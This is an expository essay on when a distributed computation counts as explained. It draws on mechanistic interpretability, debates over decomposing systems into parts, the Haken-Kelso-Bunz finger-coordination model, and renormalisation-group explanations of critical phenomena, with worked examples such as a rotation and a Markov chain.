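# When a distributed computation counts as explained

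## What it takes to explain a computation that has no separate parts

A distributed computation is one that many simple units carry out at once. Brains and artificial neural networks both compute this way, and physicists face a similar problem with matter, where the behaviour of a fluid depends on enormous numbers of particles together. The usual way to explain a complicated system is to find its parts, work out what each one does, and show how together they produce the system's behaviour. This works for some distributed computations once somebody has found the right parts, but it may not work for others. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether anything other than a list of parts and what each one does can explain a computation.

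Biologists and philosophers were already having this disagreement about organisms in the 1960s and 1970s, and several of the most useful distinctions date from then. It has carried over into mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs.

### Units, weights and activation space

An artificial neural network is a long piece of arithmetic. It consists of units, also known as neurons, each of which holds one number, its activation. To get that number, a unit takes the activations of the units that feed into it, multiplies each by a constant (a weight), adds up the results along with one more constant, and passes the sum through some simple function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero:

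a_new = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Units are usually arranged in layers, with numbers entering at one end and leaving at the other. In a recurrent network, activations also feed back into the same units at the next time step, so the network has a state that changes over time.

A training procedure called gradient descent sets a network's weights, so no person chooses them. It typically starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly to reduce the error on a set of examples. The resulting network does its task but comes with no explanation of how.

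The activations of a layer with n units are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional space, called the activation space. That point is the layer's state at a given moment. The network may encode a quantity along a direction in this space. Multiplying each activation by the direction's matching coordinate and adding the products gives the state's reading along that direction. For example, in a layer with two units, the state (3, 1) has a reading of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The state (1, 2.5) has the same reading. If the rest of the network uses only this reading, the two states have the same effect on it, which no one could tell by watching either unit alone.

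In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes an internal state and then runs the rest of the network. Ablation, the crudest kind, removes a unit or a direction by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different input, and steering moves the state some distance along a chosen direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists all three as ordinary ways to infer what an internal component does from its effect on behaviour.

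Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have every weight of the network, can repeat any experiment exactly, and can intervene anywhere to any precision, yet still do not understand the system. More measurement of the same kind will not help, because researchers lack a description of it.

### Three ways of having no parts

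People who say that a network has no parts can mean quite different things by it.

People who call a computation distributed usually mean that no single unit performs it. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists and deep-learning researchers have both found the activity of individual neurons a poor guide to how the system computes. But a quantity can be spread over a thousand units and still be separate from everything else, as long as it has its own direction in the space of the units' activity. Many researchers suspect that networks store features this way, along directions almost at right angles to one another. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue for explaining networks by their components, and they expect some of those components to be "exotic and distributed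 structures".

Others have in mind a variable that is present on every input. A part is easiest to spot when it is usually inactive, because researchers can compare the inputs that activate it with those that don't. A quantity that always has some value, such as the length of the text so far, doesn't allow this comparison. That makes it harder to find but reveals little about the system. A car's fuel tank also always has some level, and mechanics can still explain what the fuel does. The variable is a part if researchers can raise or lower its value and state the effect without describing everything else.

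In the remaining case, the contributions depend on one another so strongly that none can be stated alone. Only a computation like this should be called holistic. Suppose twenty switches control a lamp, and someone has decided by coin toss whether the lamp is on for each of the 1,048,576 settings of the switches. Flipping switch seven sometimes turns the lamp on and sometimes turns it off, depending on the other nineteen, and there is almost certainly no pattern in that dependence. Describing what switch seven does therefore requires giving the whole table of settings. One could call each row of the table a part, but then the list of parts would just be the list of behaviours.

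A computation is holistic if no *available* description gives it parts with separate roles, so it may stop counting as holistic if someone finds a better description. Herbert Simon observed in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that "recoding" a system can reveal redundancy that was already there. For example, the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 can be recoded as the rule "add two". He added that a structure with no redundancy is its own simplest description. The coin-toss table is such a structure, but nobody can tell whether a trained network is one just by looking at how tangled its weights appear.

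### The separability requirement, and what speaks for it

The separability requirement is the view that a system is explained only when its behaviour has been traced to separable parts and their organisation. It is closest to the school that philosophers call the new mechanism, whose earliest clear statement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, was William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's book *Discovering Complexity*. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Explanation* defines a mechanism as something that performs its function because of its component parts, their operations and their organisation. This definition does not strictly require the parts to be separable, but researchers who look for them mostly assume that they are.

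Separable parts are worth looking for because testing them one at a time takes far fewer tries than testing them in combination. Simon illustrates this with a safe that has ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar searching blindly has to try about half of the 100¹⁰ combinations, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, which takes about five hundred tries. An interpretability researcher studying a network of many units faces a similar search, and separable parts help in the same way as the clicks.

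Parts can also be put back together to check an explanation. If it has their roles right, the assembled parts should reproduce the behaviour. A part found in one place may also turn up in another, and knowing its role can help people predict what will happen in cases nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If a paper label reading "phone" is stuck on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. People had not foreseen this mistake from ordinary testing. Investigators then found units inside CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to expect with other objects.

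On Simon's account, the parts do not have to be entirely separate. In what he called a nearly decomposable system, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in aggregate. His example was a building with perfect outer insulation, well-insulated walls between rooms, and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. If temperatures initially vary throughout the building, within hours each room reaches an even temperature, though the rooms still differ, and within days the whole building is nearly uniform. Once the rooms have settled, one thermometer per room is enough. Simon inferred that complex systems without this structure "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". He left open whether the world is built in nearly separate layers or whether we only notice the parts that are.

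The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt asked when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions. The property must stay the same when one rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones; it must change only in amount when one adds or removes parts; it must survive taking the system apart and regrouping it; and the parts must not help or hinder one another in producing it. Mass meets all four conditions, but almost no other property does. The total gain of idealised amplifiers in series is the same whatever their order, but it changes if some of them are wired in parallel. Haemoglobin fails because its four subunits handle oxygen more efficiently together than they would apart. Haemoglobin can still be explained, and an oscillator circuit is a standard example of explanation by parts even though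 none of its components oscillates by itself. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, had already concluded that emergence, in the sense of failing these conditions, is compatible with reduction. So a computation that is not a sum of its parts need not be holistic.

It matters more whether a part behaves the same inside the system as outside it. Wimsatt quotes the biologist Richard Levins, who contrasts engineered circuits, whose parts one can specify fully on the bench, with evolved systems, whose subsystems have developed together and "are not even obviously separable". In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) similarly distinguish component systems, whose parts work the same way inside as outside, from integrated systems, whose organisation helps determine what each part does. Testing a part of an integrated system in isolation can therefore give the wrong answer. Bechtel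 and Richardson's two research strategies, decomposition (distinguishing the components) and localisation (assigning functions to structures), both assume that nature divides into nearly separate levels, an assumption that is sometimes false. Biochemists run the same risk when they infer the behaviour of a whole metabolic pathway from steps studied in isolation, a practice that the thesis *Decomposing complexity* examines at length.

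Simon's argument for expecting parts in anything that evolved transfers badly to trained networks. He imagined two watchmakers whom callers keep interrupting. The one who builds stable subassemblies loses little work each time, while the one who must assemble a thousand pieces in one go takes about four thousand times as long per watch. By the same reasoning, evolution will mostly produce things made of stable parts. But gradient descent adjusts all the weights together and doesn't lose its progress between steps, so it has no similar need for stable parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a different reason for hope. The training data come from a world with regularities in it, and a network that copes with new inputs must have captured some of them. That seems right, but it only shows that the network has some kind of structure, which need not divide into parts. They present the further claim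 that humans can understand what such networks have learned as a conjecture.

### A rotation that does and does not come apart

A very small system shows how much hangs on the choice of description. Its state is two numbers, x and y, and at each step it turns the point (x, y) by 60 degrees around the origin:

x_new = 0.5x − 0.866y

y_new = 0.866x + 0.5y

The state moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.866), then (−0.5, 0.866), then (−1, 0), and returns to (1, 0) after six steps.

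The coordinates x and y cannot be treated as separate parts, because neither determines its own next value. For example, x = 0.5 occurs twice in the cycle, followed once by −0.5 and once by 1. Choosing different axes does not help. For the coordinate along some direction to evolve by itself, each step would have to multiply it by a constant λ, and for this rotation λ must satisfy λ² − λ + 1 = 0, which has no real solution. This is also clear geometrically, because a turn of 60 degrees carries every line through the origin onto a different line.

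Ablation does no better. When the state is (0.5, 0.866), setting y to zero moves the point to (0.5, 0), which halves its distance from the origin and reduces its angle from 60 degrees to 0. An experimenter who ablated x and y in turn would learn that both matter, but not what either does.

We can describe the state by its distance from the origin and its angle. The distance stays constant while the angle increases by 60 degrees at each step, so the angle alone fully describes the motion. An experimenter can also use the angle to intervene. Adding 60 degrees by hand makes the system run exactly one step ahead of where it would have been.

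Complex numbers separate the system completely, into the coordinates z = x + iy and z* = x − iy. Each step multiplies z by 0.5 + 0.866i and z* by 0.5 − 0.866i, so the two evolve independently. But as long as x and y are real numbers, z determines z*, so no experiment on the real system could change one while holding the other fixed. The ability to do that is the main reason for wanting separate parts.

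If we observe the system only at every third step, it turns by 180 degrees between observations, so x becomes −x and y becomes −y. Every direction then evolves by itself, and we can split the system into independent parts along any pair of axes.

Whether a system has parts therefore depends on what its description may use, such as single units, any real direction, complex or curved coordinates, or a longer time step. Wimsatt likewise holds that each of his four conditions holds or fails relative to a way of dividing up the system. Defenders of separability can rightly say that the plane in which the point turns is itself a part, distinct from whatever else a large network is doing. Within that plane, though, the explanation is a rule for how the point moves rather than a list of parts.

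Researchers disagree about how freely the vocabulary of an explanation can be chosen. Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true decomposition and would judge each candidate by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given line of research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structures, which a proposed explanation matches more or less closely. The two views hardly differ on the rotation, because angles and complex numbers are interchangeable descriptions of it. They differ more when two descriptions imply different results for an intervention. At least one description must then be wrong, so it is hard to accept both. Too much freedom is also a problem because, with a rich enough vocabulary, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm. This problem affects causal abstraction,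 the formal method for making such matches.

### What else could explain, and how to tell

When listing parts cannot explain a computation, four other kinds of explanation are available. A geometrical explanation describes the shape that a network's states form in activation space and shows how the computation uses that shape. A dynamical explanation gives the law by which the state moves and the points where it comes to rest. An algorithmic explanation gives a short series of steps that the system carries out, whatever it is made of. In He and colleagues' example, a cash register adds digits and carries, whether it is built from gears or silicon. A coarse-grained explanation groups many detailed states together and shows that the behaviour depends only on which group the state is in.

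The rotation has all four: a circle, a law of motion, the instruction "add 60 degrees", and a description of the state at every third step. Stricter mechanists would not accept any of them as an explanation until someone has mapped the variables onto components.

Comparing such different accounts requires tests that do not assume the computation has separate parts. This report uses its own checklist of five questions. They draw on the literature, but none of the works cited proposes them as a set, and few of the cases below have evidence on all five.

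One test of an account is whether it predicts behaviour that nobody used in building it. A list of the six positions that the rotating point visits from (1, 0) predicts every later step of that run, but it predicts nothing if the point starts at (2, 0). The angle rule predicts the point's positions from either start. Yet prediction can succeed without any explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model known only by its inputs and outputs to an oracle, which one may trust on its record without knowing why it is right.

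If an explanation of a distributed computation is right, someone should be able to alter what it names and get the result it implies. This test rules out many coincidences, but a researcher can pass it and still understand little. They may find a direction that reliably steers a model without knowing why it works, and an ablation that ruins performance shows only that whatever was removed was needed.

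One test of an explanation is whether it follows from the system's own structure. The 60-degree rule passes because it follows from the four coefficients in the equations, while a curve fitted to observations of the point would fail, however closely it matched them. But this test is not enough, because the full set of weights also passes it perfectly, and we can have all the weights and still be unable to explain the computation.

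One test of an explanation is whether it gives a shorter description of the computation. Simon shows how an array of 64 letters can be written in only 35 symbols by naming its repeating blocks. Much of what we call understanding seems to be compression of this kind, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a zip file of some data need not help anyone understand the data better.

One test of an explanation is how much it leaves unexplained, both in the network's behaviour and in its internal activity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that merely produces the network's outputs from one whose intermediate steps match the network's own. The first kind can account for all of the behaviour and still leave much of the internal activity unexplained. It is easy to leave little unexplained if one is willing to write everything down. The complete table for the twenty switches omits nothing,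 gives the right answer for every flip of every switch, and is the structure of the system. But it has over a million rows, and reading them all would not tell anyone what switch seven is for.

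## Finger coordination: an equation with no components

The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger movements is a single equation, much shorter than the table for the twenty switches. It has no variables for muscles, nerves or individual fingers, but it predicted several effects that experimenters later confirmed. Since the 1990s, philosophers have used it as a test case for whether an explanation needs to mention parts.

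### Two fingers and one equation

Fuchs and Kelso (2009) remark in *Movement Coordination* that generations of students have done the experiment in class. A person wags both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, so that one finger bends while the other straightens (anti-phase). The person then speeds up, and at some critical pace the fingers involuntarily switch to the mirror-image pattern, in which both bend together and both straighten together (in-phase). A person who starts in phase stays in phase, whether speeding up or slowing down.

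Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements*, set out to reproduce this switch. Their equation follows only the relative phase φ, the amount by which one finger is ahead of the other in its back-and-forth cycle. It is 0 for in-phase movement and π (180 degrees) for anti-phase. It changes at the rate

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive. The term −a sin φ pushes φ towards 0 from everywhere except exactly π. The term −2b sin 2φ pushes it towards 0 or π, whichever is nearer. Near anti-phase the two terms therefore work against each other, and the ratio b/a settles which of them wins. The modellers assume that this ratio falls as the pace rises.

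To find where anti-phase gives way, put φ = π + ε, where ε is a small deviation in radians. Then sin φ is about −ε and sin 2φ is about 2ε, so

dε/dt ≈ aε − 4bε = (a − 4b)ε

If 4b is larger than a, the deviation shrinks and anti-phase is an attractor, a state to which the system returns after a small disturbance. The deviation grows once b/a falls below 1/4. The same calculation near φ = 0 gives dε/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)ε, so the deviation always shrinks and in-phase movement is stable at every pace.

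The table gives values on either side of the threshold, with time in units that make a equal to 1. The last column is calculated from the point between the two patterns where φ does not change, cos φ = −a/(4b). Beyond that point, φ moves to 0.

| b/a | Growth rate of a small deviation | A 6° deviation after 3 units of time | Push needed to dislodge anti-phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (slow) | −1 | 0.3° | more than 60° |
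| 0.3 (faster) | −0.2 | 3.3° | more than 34° |
| 0.2 (past the threshold) | +0.2 | about 11° | any |

### What the equation predicts

Reproducing the switch is no great achievement, because Haken, Kelso and Bunz were looking for an equation that would do it. *Nonlinear Oscillators At Our Fingertips*, a mathematical exposition of the model, lists the switch among four experimental findings they wanted to reproduce.

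The equation also implies that someone who has switched to in-phase and then slows down will not switch back at the pace where they first switched. Anti-phase becomes an attractor again at that pace, but φ is already at 0 and nothing moves it away. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, counts this as a prediction. Fuchs and Kelso list it among the observations that the modelling started from, and say that a model that only reproduces what went into it is not worth much.

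Better evidence comes from the behaviour just before the switch. The equation implies that as the threshold approaches, the fingers wobble more and recover more slowly from a small disturbance. As the table shows, recovery is five times slower at b/a = 0.3 than at 0.5. φ is like a ball rolling in a landscape of height −a cos φ − b cos 2φ, with a valley at each attractor. The ridge around the anti-phase valley is 0.25 high at b/a = 0.5 and 0.017 high at 0.3. Random jostling that made little difference at a slow pace can now carry the ball over the ridge before the valley has disappeared.

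*Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning* (Zanone and Kelso, 1992) cites experiments that found the larger fluctuations and the slower recovery. *Dynamics governs switching among pattern* (Kelso, Scholz and Schöner, 1988) reports that the time the fingers take to switch also closely matches the theory. These results count against a rival view, on which the brain stores each pattern as a motor program and changes programs above a certain pace. That view gives no reason to expect larger fluctuations or slower recovery before a switch. Kelso co-wrote all these reports, so more confirmation from people with less invested in the model would be welcome.

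Fuchs and Kelso also extend the equation to limbs with different natural frequencies, such as an arm and a leg, by adding a constant for the difference. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and a constant of 0.1, the resting points move by about 2 degrees near in-phase and about 6 degrees near anti-phase. When anti-phase becomes unstable, φ now tends to move in one particular direction. If the difference is large enough, neither pattern is stable and one limb repeatedly gains a full cycle on the other. They report that experiments confirm these consequences too.

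So the model predicts new behaviour and captures much of it in one ratio. It also passes one kind of intervention test, in which an experimenter changes φ directly by knocking a finger off its rhythm and then times the recovery.

### Putting the fingers back in

The equation for φ gives no reason why b/a should fall as the pace rises. A more detailed version of the model supplies one. It treats each finger as an oscillator that keeps up its own rhythm and returns to it after a knock, and it adds a coupling that lets each finger's movement affect the other's. From this Fuchs and Kelso derive

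a = −α − 2βr² and b = βr²/2

where α and β describe the coupling and r measures the size of the swings. Take α = −1 and β = 1. When r² is 0.3, a is 0.4 and b is 0.15, so b/a is 0.375 and anti-phase is stable. When r² is 0.2, a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, so b/a is about 0.17 and anti-phase is unstable. People make smaller swings as they speed up, and on this account that is why they lose the anti-phase pattern.

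This looks much more like an explanation by parts, but the choice of parts is partly guesswork. The modellers chose the oscillators to match the shape of real finger movements, and they chose the coupling because it leads to the right equation for φ. An ordinary spring between the fingers would not lead to that equation, but several other couplings would, and Fuchs and Kelso admit that none of them is very intuitive. The derivation therefore shows that two coupled oscillators could produce the switch, but not what couples them in the body.

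There is even some doubt about what φ should measure. Haken, Kelso and Bunz describe the in-phase pattern as one in which matching muscle groups act at the same time. But Carson, Goodman and colleagues (1995) found that the stability of movements involving several joints depended on the direction the limbs moved, not on the coupling of specific muscles. The equation works with either way of measuring φ, so it can't be used to choose between them.

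### Description or explanation

Zednik classifies the finger model as a covering-law explanation, in which the thing to be explained follows logically from a law and the conditions at the time. Newton's account of the moon's path is the standard example. A long-standing objection is that some of these laws merely summarise what they are supposed to explain. Both φ and b/a stand for observable features of the movement itself, so a critic may suspect that the equation only describes the switch in mathematical terms.

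Defenders reply that the equation also describes what would have happened at other paces and after other disturbances. Zednik thinks this misses the point, and he seems to be right, because one can know all of that without knowing why the equation holds or where it stops holding. It applies to fingers because they behave as coupled oscillators, which one can't learn from the equation itself.

David Kaplan and Carl Craver turned the complaint into a requirement in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). To explain a phenomenon rather than only describe it, a model must have variables that map onto components of the mechanism, or onto their activities, properties or organisation, and the relations between the variables must map onto causal relations between the components. The equation for φ fails because φ is a relation between two movements and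 nobody has identified anything in the body that a or b measures. The version with two oscillators does better because it has a variable for each finger, but its coupling term stands for an unknown connection.

Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein disagree and hold that a dynamical explanation can stand without any decomposition. The finger model supports them best by applying to more than fingers. Fuchs and Kelso say that the theory also holds for an arm and a leg, for the wrist and elbow of one arm, and for two people who watch each other move. Two people share no nerves or muscles. Someone who traced the mechanism in each case would find several different mechanisms and still want to know why they all switch in the same way. Kaplan and Craver's requirement cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether explanation needs components. Still, each case has two oscillating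 things and something that couples them, which a mechanist can fairly call an abstract mechanism.

Zednik thinks much of the dispute rests on a bad choice of example. Other dynamical models do describe mechanisms. One of his examples is a model by Esther Thelen and colleagues of infants who keep reaching for the place where a toy used to be. The input to its equation is the sum of three terms, one each for the layout of the task, the cue on that trial and the memory of earlier reaches. Each term stands for an operation that contributes to the reach.

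His other, harder case is Randall Beer's simulation of an agent that moves sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent's movement continuously changes what it senses, which in turn changes its movement. Beer worked out what each side of this loop contributes, although several philosophers had thought that such mutual influence rules out explanation by parts. For every position of the object, he calculated the speed the agent would settle into if its input stayed fixed, then traced how the agent's motion carries it from one position to the next. Altering this map of speeds changes how often the agent catches things, and one can tell from the map whether it will catch more or fewer.

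Equations of motion can therefore describe parts, and Kaplan (2015) similarly argues that dynamical and mechanistic modelling are allies. But this does not make the finger equation a mechanistic explanation, and Zednik still treats it as a covering-law one. Gervais defends such models as sources of understanding, which is plausible here because someone who has followed the derivation can see why anti-phase gives way while in-phase does not, and why the wobbling comes first. Kelso wanted more than this. In *Traversing Scales of Brain and Behavioral Organization I*, he, Fuchs and Jirsa state their goal as "Derive behavioral laws from brain mechanisms", which is close to what the mechanists were asking for.

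### Burnston's case against the holists

Chemero and Silberstein also make a more general argument, which Burnston calls a holist inference in *Getting over Atomism*. In a complex system, what a part does may depend on context, on its interactions from moment to moment, or on the pattern of connections in the whole. The holist concludes that such a system cannot be decomposed, and that a dynamical or network explanation must therefore replace a mechanistic one.

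Burnston replies that this argument works only with a hidden premise, which he calls atomism. An atomist holds that we must be able to specify a part's function with little reference to the rest of the system, and that we must explain the behaviour of the whole in terms of those functions. He agrees that complexity refutes atomism. But he argues that decomposition requires only that different parts do different things *within a given context*, and that their functions may change when the context does. He calls this weaker view contextualism.

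His main examples come from the brain. In the visual area MT, which neuroscientists long treated as the part that represents motion, 94% of cells also respond to depth, and the two responses are statistically independent. In another study, Canolty and colleagues recorded the same cells in monkeys' motor cortex while the monkeys reached with an arm and while they moved a cursor through an electrode in the brain. The cells fired in step with a background rhythm in one pattern during reaching and in another during cursor control, and each pattern recurred whenever its task did. The interaction between cells and rhythm is dynamic enough to satisfy a holist, but one can still say what the cells are doing in each task.

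He replies similarly to Charles Rathkopf, who holds that decomposition has failed once an explanation relies on properties of a whole network. One such property is betweenness centrality, the share of shortest paths between other points that pass through a given point. Watrous and colleagues computed it for brain areas while people recalled either how close together some shops were or the order in which they had visited them. The medial temporal lobe scored highest in both tasks, while prefrontal areas scored higher for order and parietal areas for distance. They used these scores to propose a separate role for the medial temporal lobe, so a measure of the whole network helped them identify parts.

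This objection to the inference succeeds, because the inference is supposed to hold generally and researchers have divided these complex systems into parts with different functions. It does not show that every system is decomposable, as Burnston acknowledges. He also notes that the studies he relies on are mostly correlational, although in one experiment on rats, interrupting the synchrony between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex impaired memory encoding.

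A holist's best answer is probably that contextualism makes decomposition too easy. If contexts can be as narrow as one likes, even the coin-toss lamp has parts with functions. With the other nineteen switches set in one particular way, switch seven turns the lamp on, and that is its function in that context. Burnston would say that a useful context covers many cases, as when MT represents depth whether or not the object is moving. That is a good reply for MT, but somebody has to discover such contexts, and some systems may have none. Burnston concedes something close to this when he allows that a system might be so causally integrated that no context can be separated from what came before it.

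The fingers raise a further difficulty for Burnston. Suppose anti-phase and in-phase count as two contexts, and we can state what each finger does in both. We would still need to explain the switch from one to the other, which happens because a pattern belonging to the pair becomes unstable. Burnston recognises that something must cause a change of context, and he mentions two candidates in the brain: brief lulls in a background rhythm that make way for the next task, and a slow network of highly connected areas that selects among the other networks. He says both need more detail.

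The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Burnston no longer holds that each part has one fixed function. Chemero and Silberstein accept that biological systems have parts and that decomposition explains some of what those systems do. On the finger model, the dynamicists can claim that the stability argument explains why any two oscillators coupled in this way will switch, but the mechanists are right that it does not explain why human hands are coupled that way.

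## Fluids near the critical point: explanation by leaving out detail

The finger equation is appealing partly because it also fits arms, legs and pairs of people, which share no single mechanism. Physicists have a much more complete answer to a similar puzzle about fluids and magnets. Philosophers now use that answer as their main example of an explanation that works by leaving out detail.

### Different substances, one exponent

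When someone heats water and steam together in a strong sealed vessel, the liquid becomes less dense and the steam becomes denser. With the right amount of water inside, the two densities meet at about 374 °C and the boundary between them disappears. This is water's critical point. Carbon dioxide has one at 31 °C. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference between the two densities follows a power law:

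density difference ∝ (T_c − T)^β

The molecules and critical temperatures differ widely between fluids, but β is nearly the same. Experiments on fluids mostly give values between 0.32 and 0.33, and the best calculations give 0.326. With this exponent, getting eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the difference in density. Van der Waals's older theory, in which each molecule feels only the average pull of all the others, gives 0.5, so the same approach would shrink the difference almost threefold.

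Magnets also lose their magnetisation at a critical temperature. If the atoms can point only up or down, the magnetisation vanishes with the same exponent as the density difference in a fluid. Physicists put these magnets and fluids in one universality class, which *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines as a set of systems that behave similarly even though they may differ drastically in their physics. Magnets whose atoms can point in any direction belong to another class, with an exponent near 0.37.

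As with the fingers, tracing the mechanism in each substance separately would not solve the puzzle of why they all behave alike.

### Group, average, rescale, repeat

The solution is a method called the renormalisation group, which Kenneth Wilson and other physicists developed around 1970. It is easiest to follow in a model magnet, a grid of atoms that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. A fluid fits the same model if one divides space into small cells and marks each as full or empty. A single number, K, measures how strongly the atoms tend to align relative to the temperature, so heating the magnet lowers K.

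Near the critical point, aligned patches come in every size up to some largest typical size, called the correlation length, which grows without limit as the temperature approaches T_c. No one scale is the right one to study, so physicists work through the scales in turn. Take a flat sheet of atoms on a triangular grid. First group the atoms in threes. Then average each group by majority vote, so that it becomes a single block pointing up or down. Next, shrink the picture by a factor of √3, so that neighbouring blocks are as far apart as neighbouring atoms were. Finally, work out how strongly the blocks tend to align, and repeat the whole procedure on them. In the simplest approximation, the new strength is

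K_new = 2K × [(e^(3K) + e^(−K)) / (e^(3K) + 3e^(−K))]²

This formula leaves K unchanged at about 0.336, the critical point. Starting from 0.340, four rounds give 0.343, 0.347, 0.355 and 0.368, and K keeps rising until all the blocks are in the same state. Starting from 0.330, they give 0.327, 0.321, 0.312 and 0.299, and K keeps falling until the blocks no longer affect one another.

Close to 0.336, each round multiplies the distance from the critical point by 1.624 and divides all lengths by 1.732. The correlation length must therefore grow as that distance to the power −ν, where ν = ln 1.732 / ln 1.624, or about 1.13. The exact value for a flat sheet is 1. The error arises because grouping also creates weak links between distant blocks, which this formula leaves out. More careful calculations include them.

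Real materials have many details that the model lacks, such as the shape of their molecules or a weak attraction between second neighbours. Each detail adds another number alongside K, but near the critical point each round shrinks the effect of almost all of these numbers. If a round halves some difference between two substances, ten rounds reduce it to about a thousandth. At the critical point itself, patches come in every size, so the rounds can continue indefinitely, and substances that started out different end up with the same numbers. The exponents depend only on how K and a very few other quantities behave there. The details still affect where the critical point lies, which is why water and carbon dioxide have different critical temperatures.

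A few facts still matter: the number of dimensions, the number of directions in which an atom can point, and whether the forces fade quickly with distance. In a flat sheet of up-or-down atoms β is 1/8, and layered crystals that behave almost like separate sheets have values near 0.12. The theory therefore correctly predicts which changes to a substance will alter the exponent and which will not. It also starts from the forces between neighbours, so it does more than fit a curve to the measurements. It compresses a great deal by leaving most questions about any particular fluid unanswered, including why water's critical point is at 374 °C.

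### What the model explains, and what it borrows

Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that a grid of arrows, which looks nothing like water, explains the behaviour in question because physicists can show that the differences between the grid and water are irrelevant to that behaviour. On their view, a model of this kind does not explain by having features in common with the real system. Another of their examples is a model in which identical particles hop around a hexagonal grid and collide by simple rules. No fluid is made of such particles, but the model reproduces the way real fluids flow through a pipe.

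Batterman and Rice think an explanation must do more than list the features that different systems share. It must also explain why those features are necessary for the behaviour, why the remaining details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share the features at all. This directly challenges Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model's variables map onto the components of a mechanism.

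The philosopher Marc Lange objected that if belonging to the same universality class is enough for an explanation, water should help to explain the grid just as the grid helps to explain water, and nobody thinks it does. He also argued that the account risks becoming the kind it was meant to replace, since belonging to a universality class looks like one more shared feature. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) adds that renormalisation cannot answer Batterman and Rice's three questions by itself. That seems right for at least the third, because the mathematics shows what follows if a substance has short-range forces, but we need chemistry to explain why water has them.

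Defenders of renormalisation can answer the first objection by pointing out that nobody can calculate K_new without first stating which atoms interact and how strongly. The explanation of water's exponent therefore begins with facts about water's own molecules, and the grid is a convenient substitute for them once the calculation has shown that the other details do not matter. This answer makes the explanation run in the right direction, but it concedes that local interactions are part of the explanation. In *Universality caused*, Sullivan (2019) also resists the idea that ignoring irrelevant causes leaves an explanation with no causes, and she argues that philosophers' reasons for calling renormalisation noncausal do not hold up.

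Batterman and Rice are still right that the facts used in the calculation apply to all the molecules alike and that no molecule has a distinct role, which is important for distributed computation. We could call the fluid a mechanism with a vast number of identical parts, but the separability requirement would then be much weaker than its defenders usually want.

### When a coarse description can stand alone

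Universality shows that detail can be irrelevant, but we need a test to tell whether it is irrelevant in a given system. We can show how such a test works with a small Markov chain, a system that jumps between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state.

| Present state | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

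Suppose we merge B and C into one state, M. The chance of moving to A is 0.3 from either, so the result is an exact chain with two states. It moves from A to M with probability 0.2 and from M to A with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays where it is. Knowing whether the original chain is in B or C would not improve forecasts of the moves between A and M. Mathematicians call a chain that can be merged in this way lumpable.

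If B's row is changed to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, the chance of moving to A is 0.5 from B but still 0.3 from C, so M no longer has a single probability of doing so. The chance now also depends on how long the system has been in M. Just after arriving from A, the system is equally likely to be in B or C, and the chance of returning is 0.4. After one more step in M, it is probably in C, and the chance drops to about 0.37, then to about 0.35 after another. Forecasts from the merged description now depend on history, unlike those from the original chain, and even someone who uses that history forecasts less well than someone who can see B and C.

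In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) build a general theory on this contrast. They call a coarse description informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full detailed past does. They call it causally closed if an optimal predictor of the coarse states that may use all the detail needs to draw the same distinctions as one that uses only the coarse history. They prove that the two kinds of closure are equivalent. Someone who wants to control the coarse states of a closed description need only set those states, and how they do so makes no difference. This guarantee holds only if the detailed description includes everything relevant. Causal abstraction applies a similar idea to networks by coarse-graining them and checking that interventions still match.

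Closure requires more than a simple description. In one of Rosas and colleagues' counterexamples, a system has four states. States 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, while 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4. If we merge 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and start the system with all four states equally likely, the merged sequence is indistinguishable from tosses of a fair coin, so its history doesn't help predict the next toss. But anyone who can see which of the four states the system is in can predict the next toss with certainty. Simple statistics at the coarse level are therefore no evidence that the detail is irrelevant.

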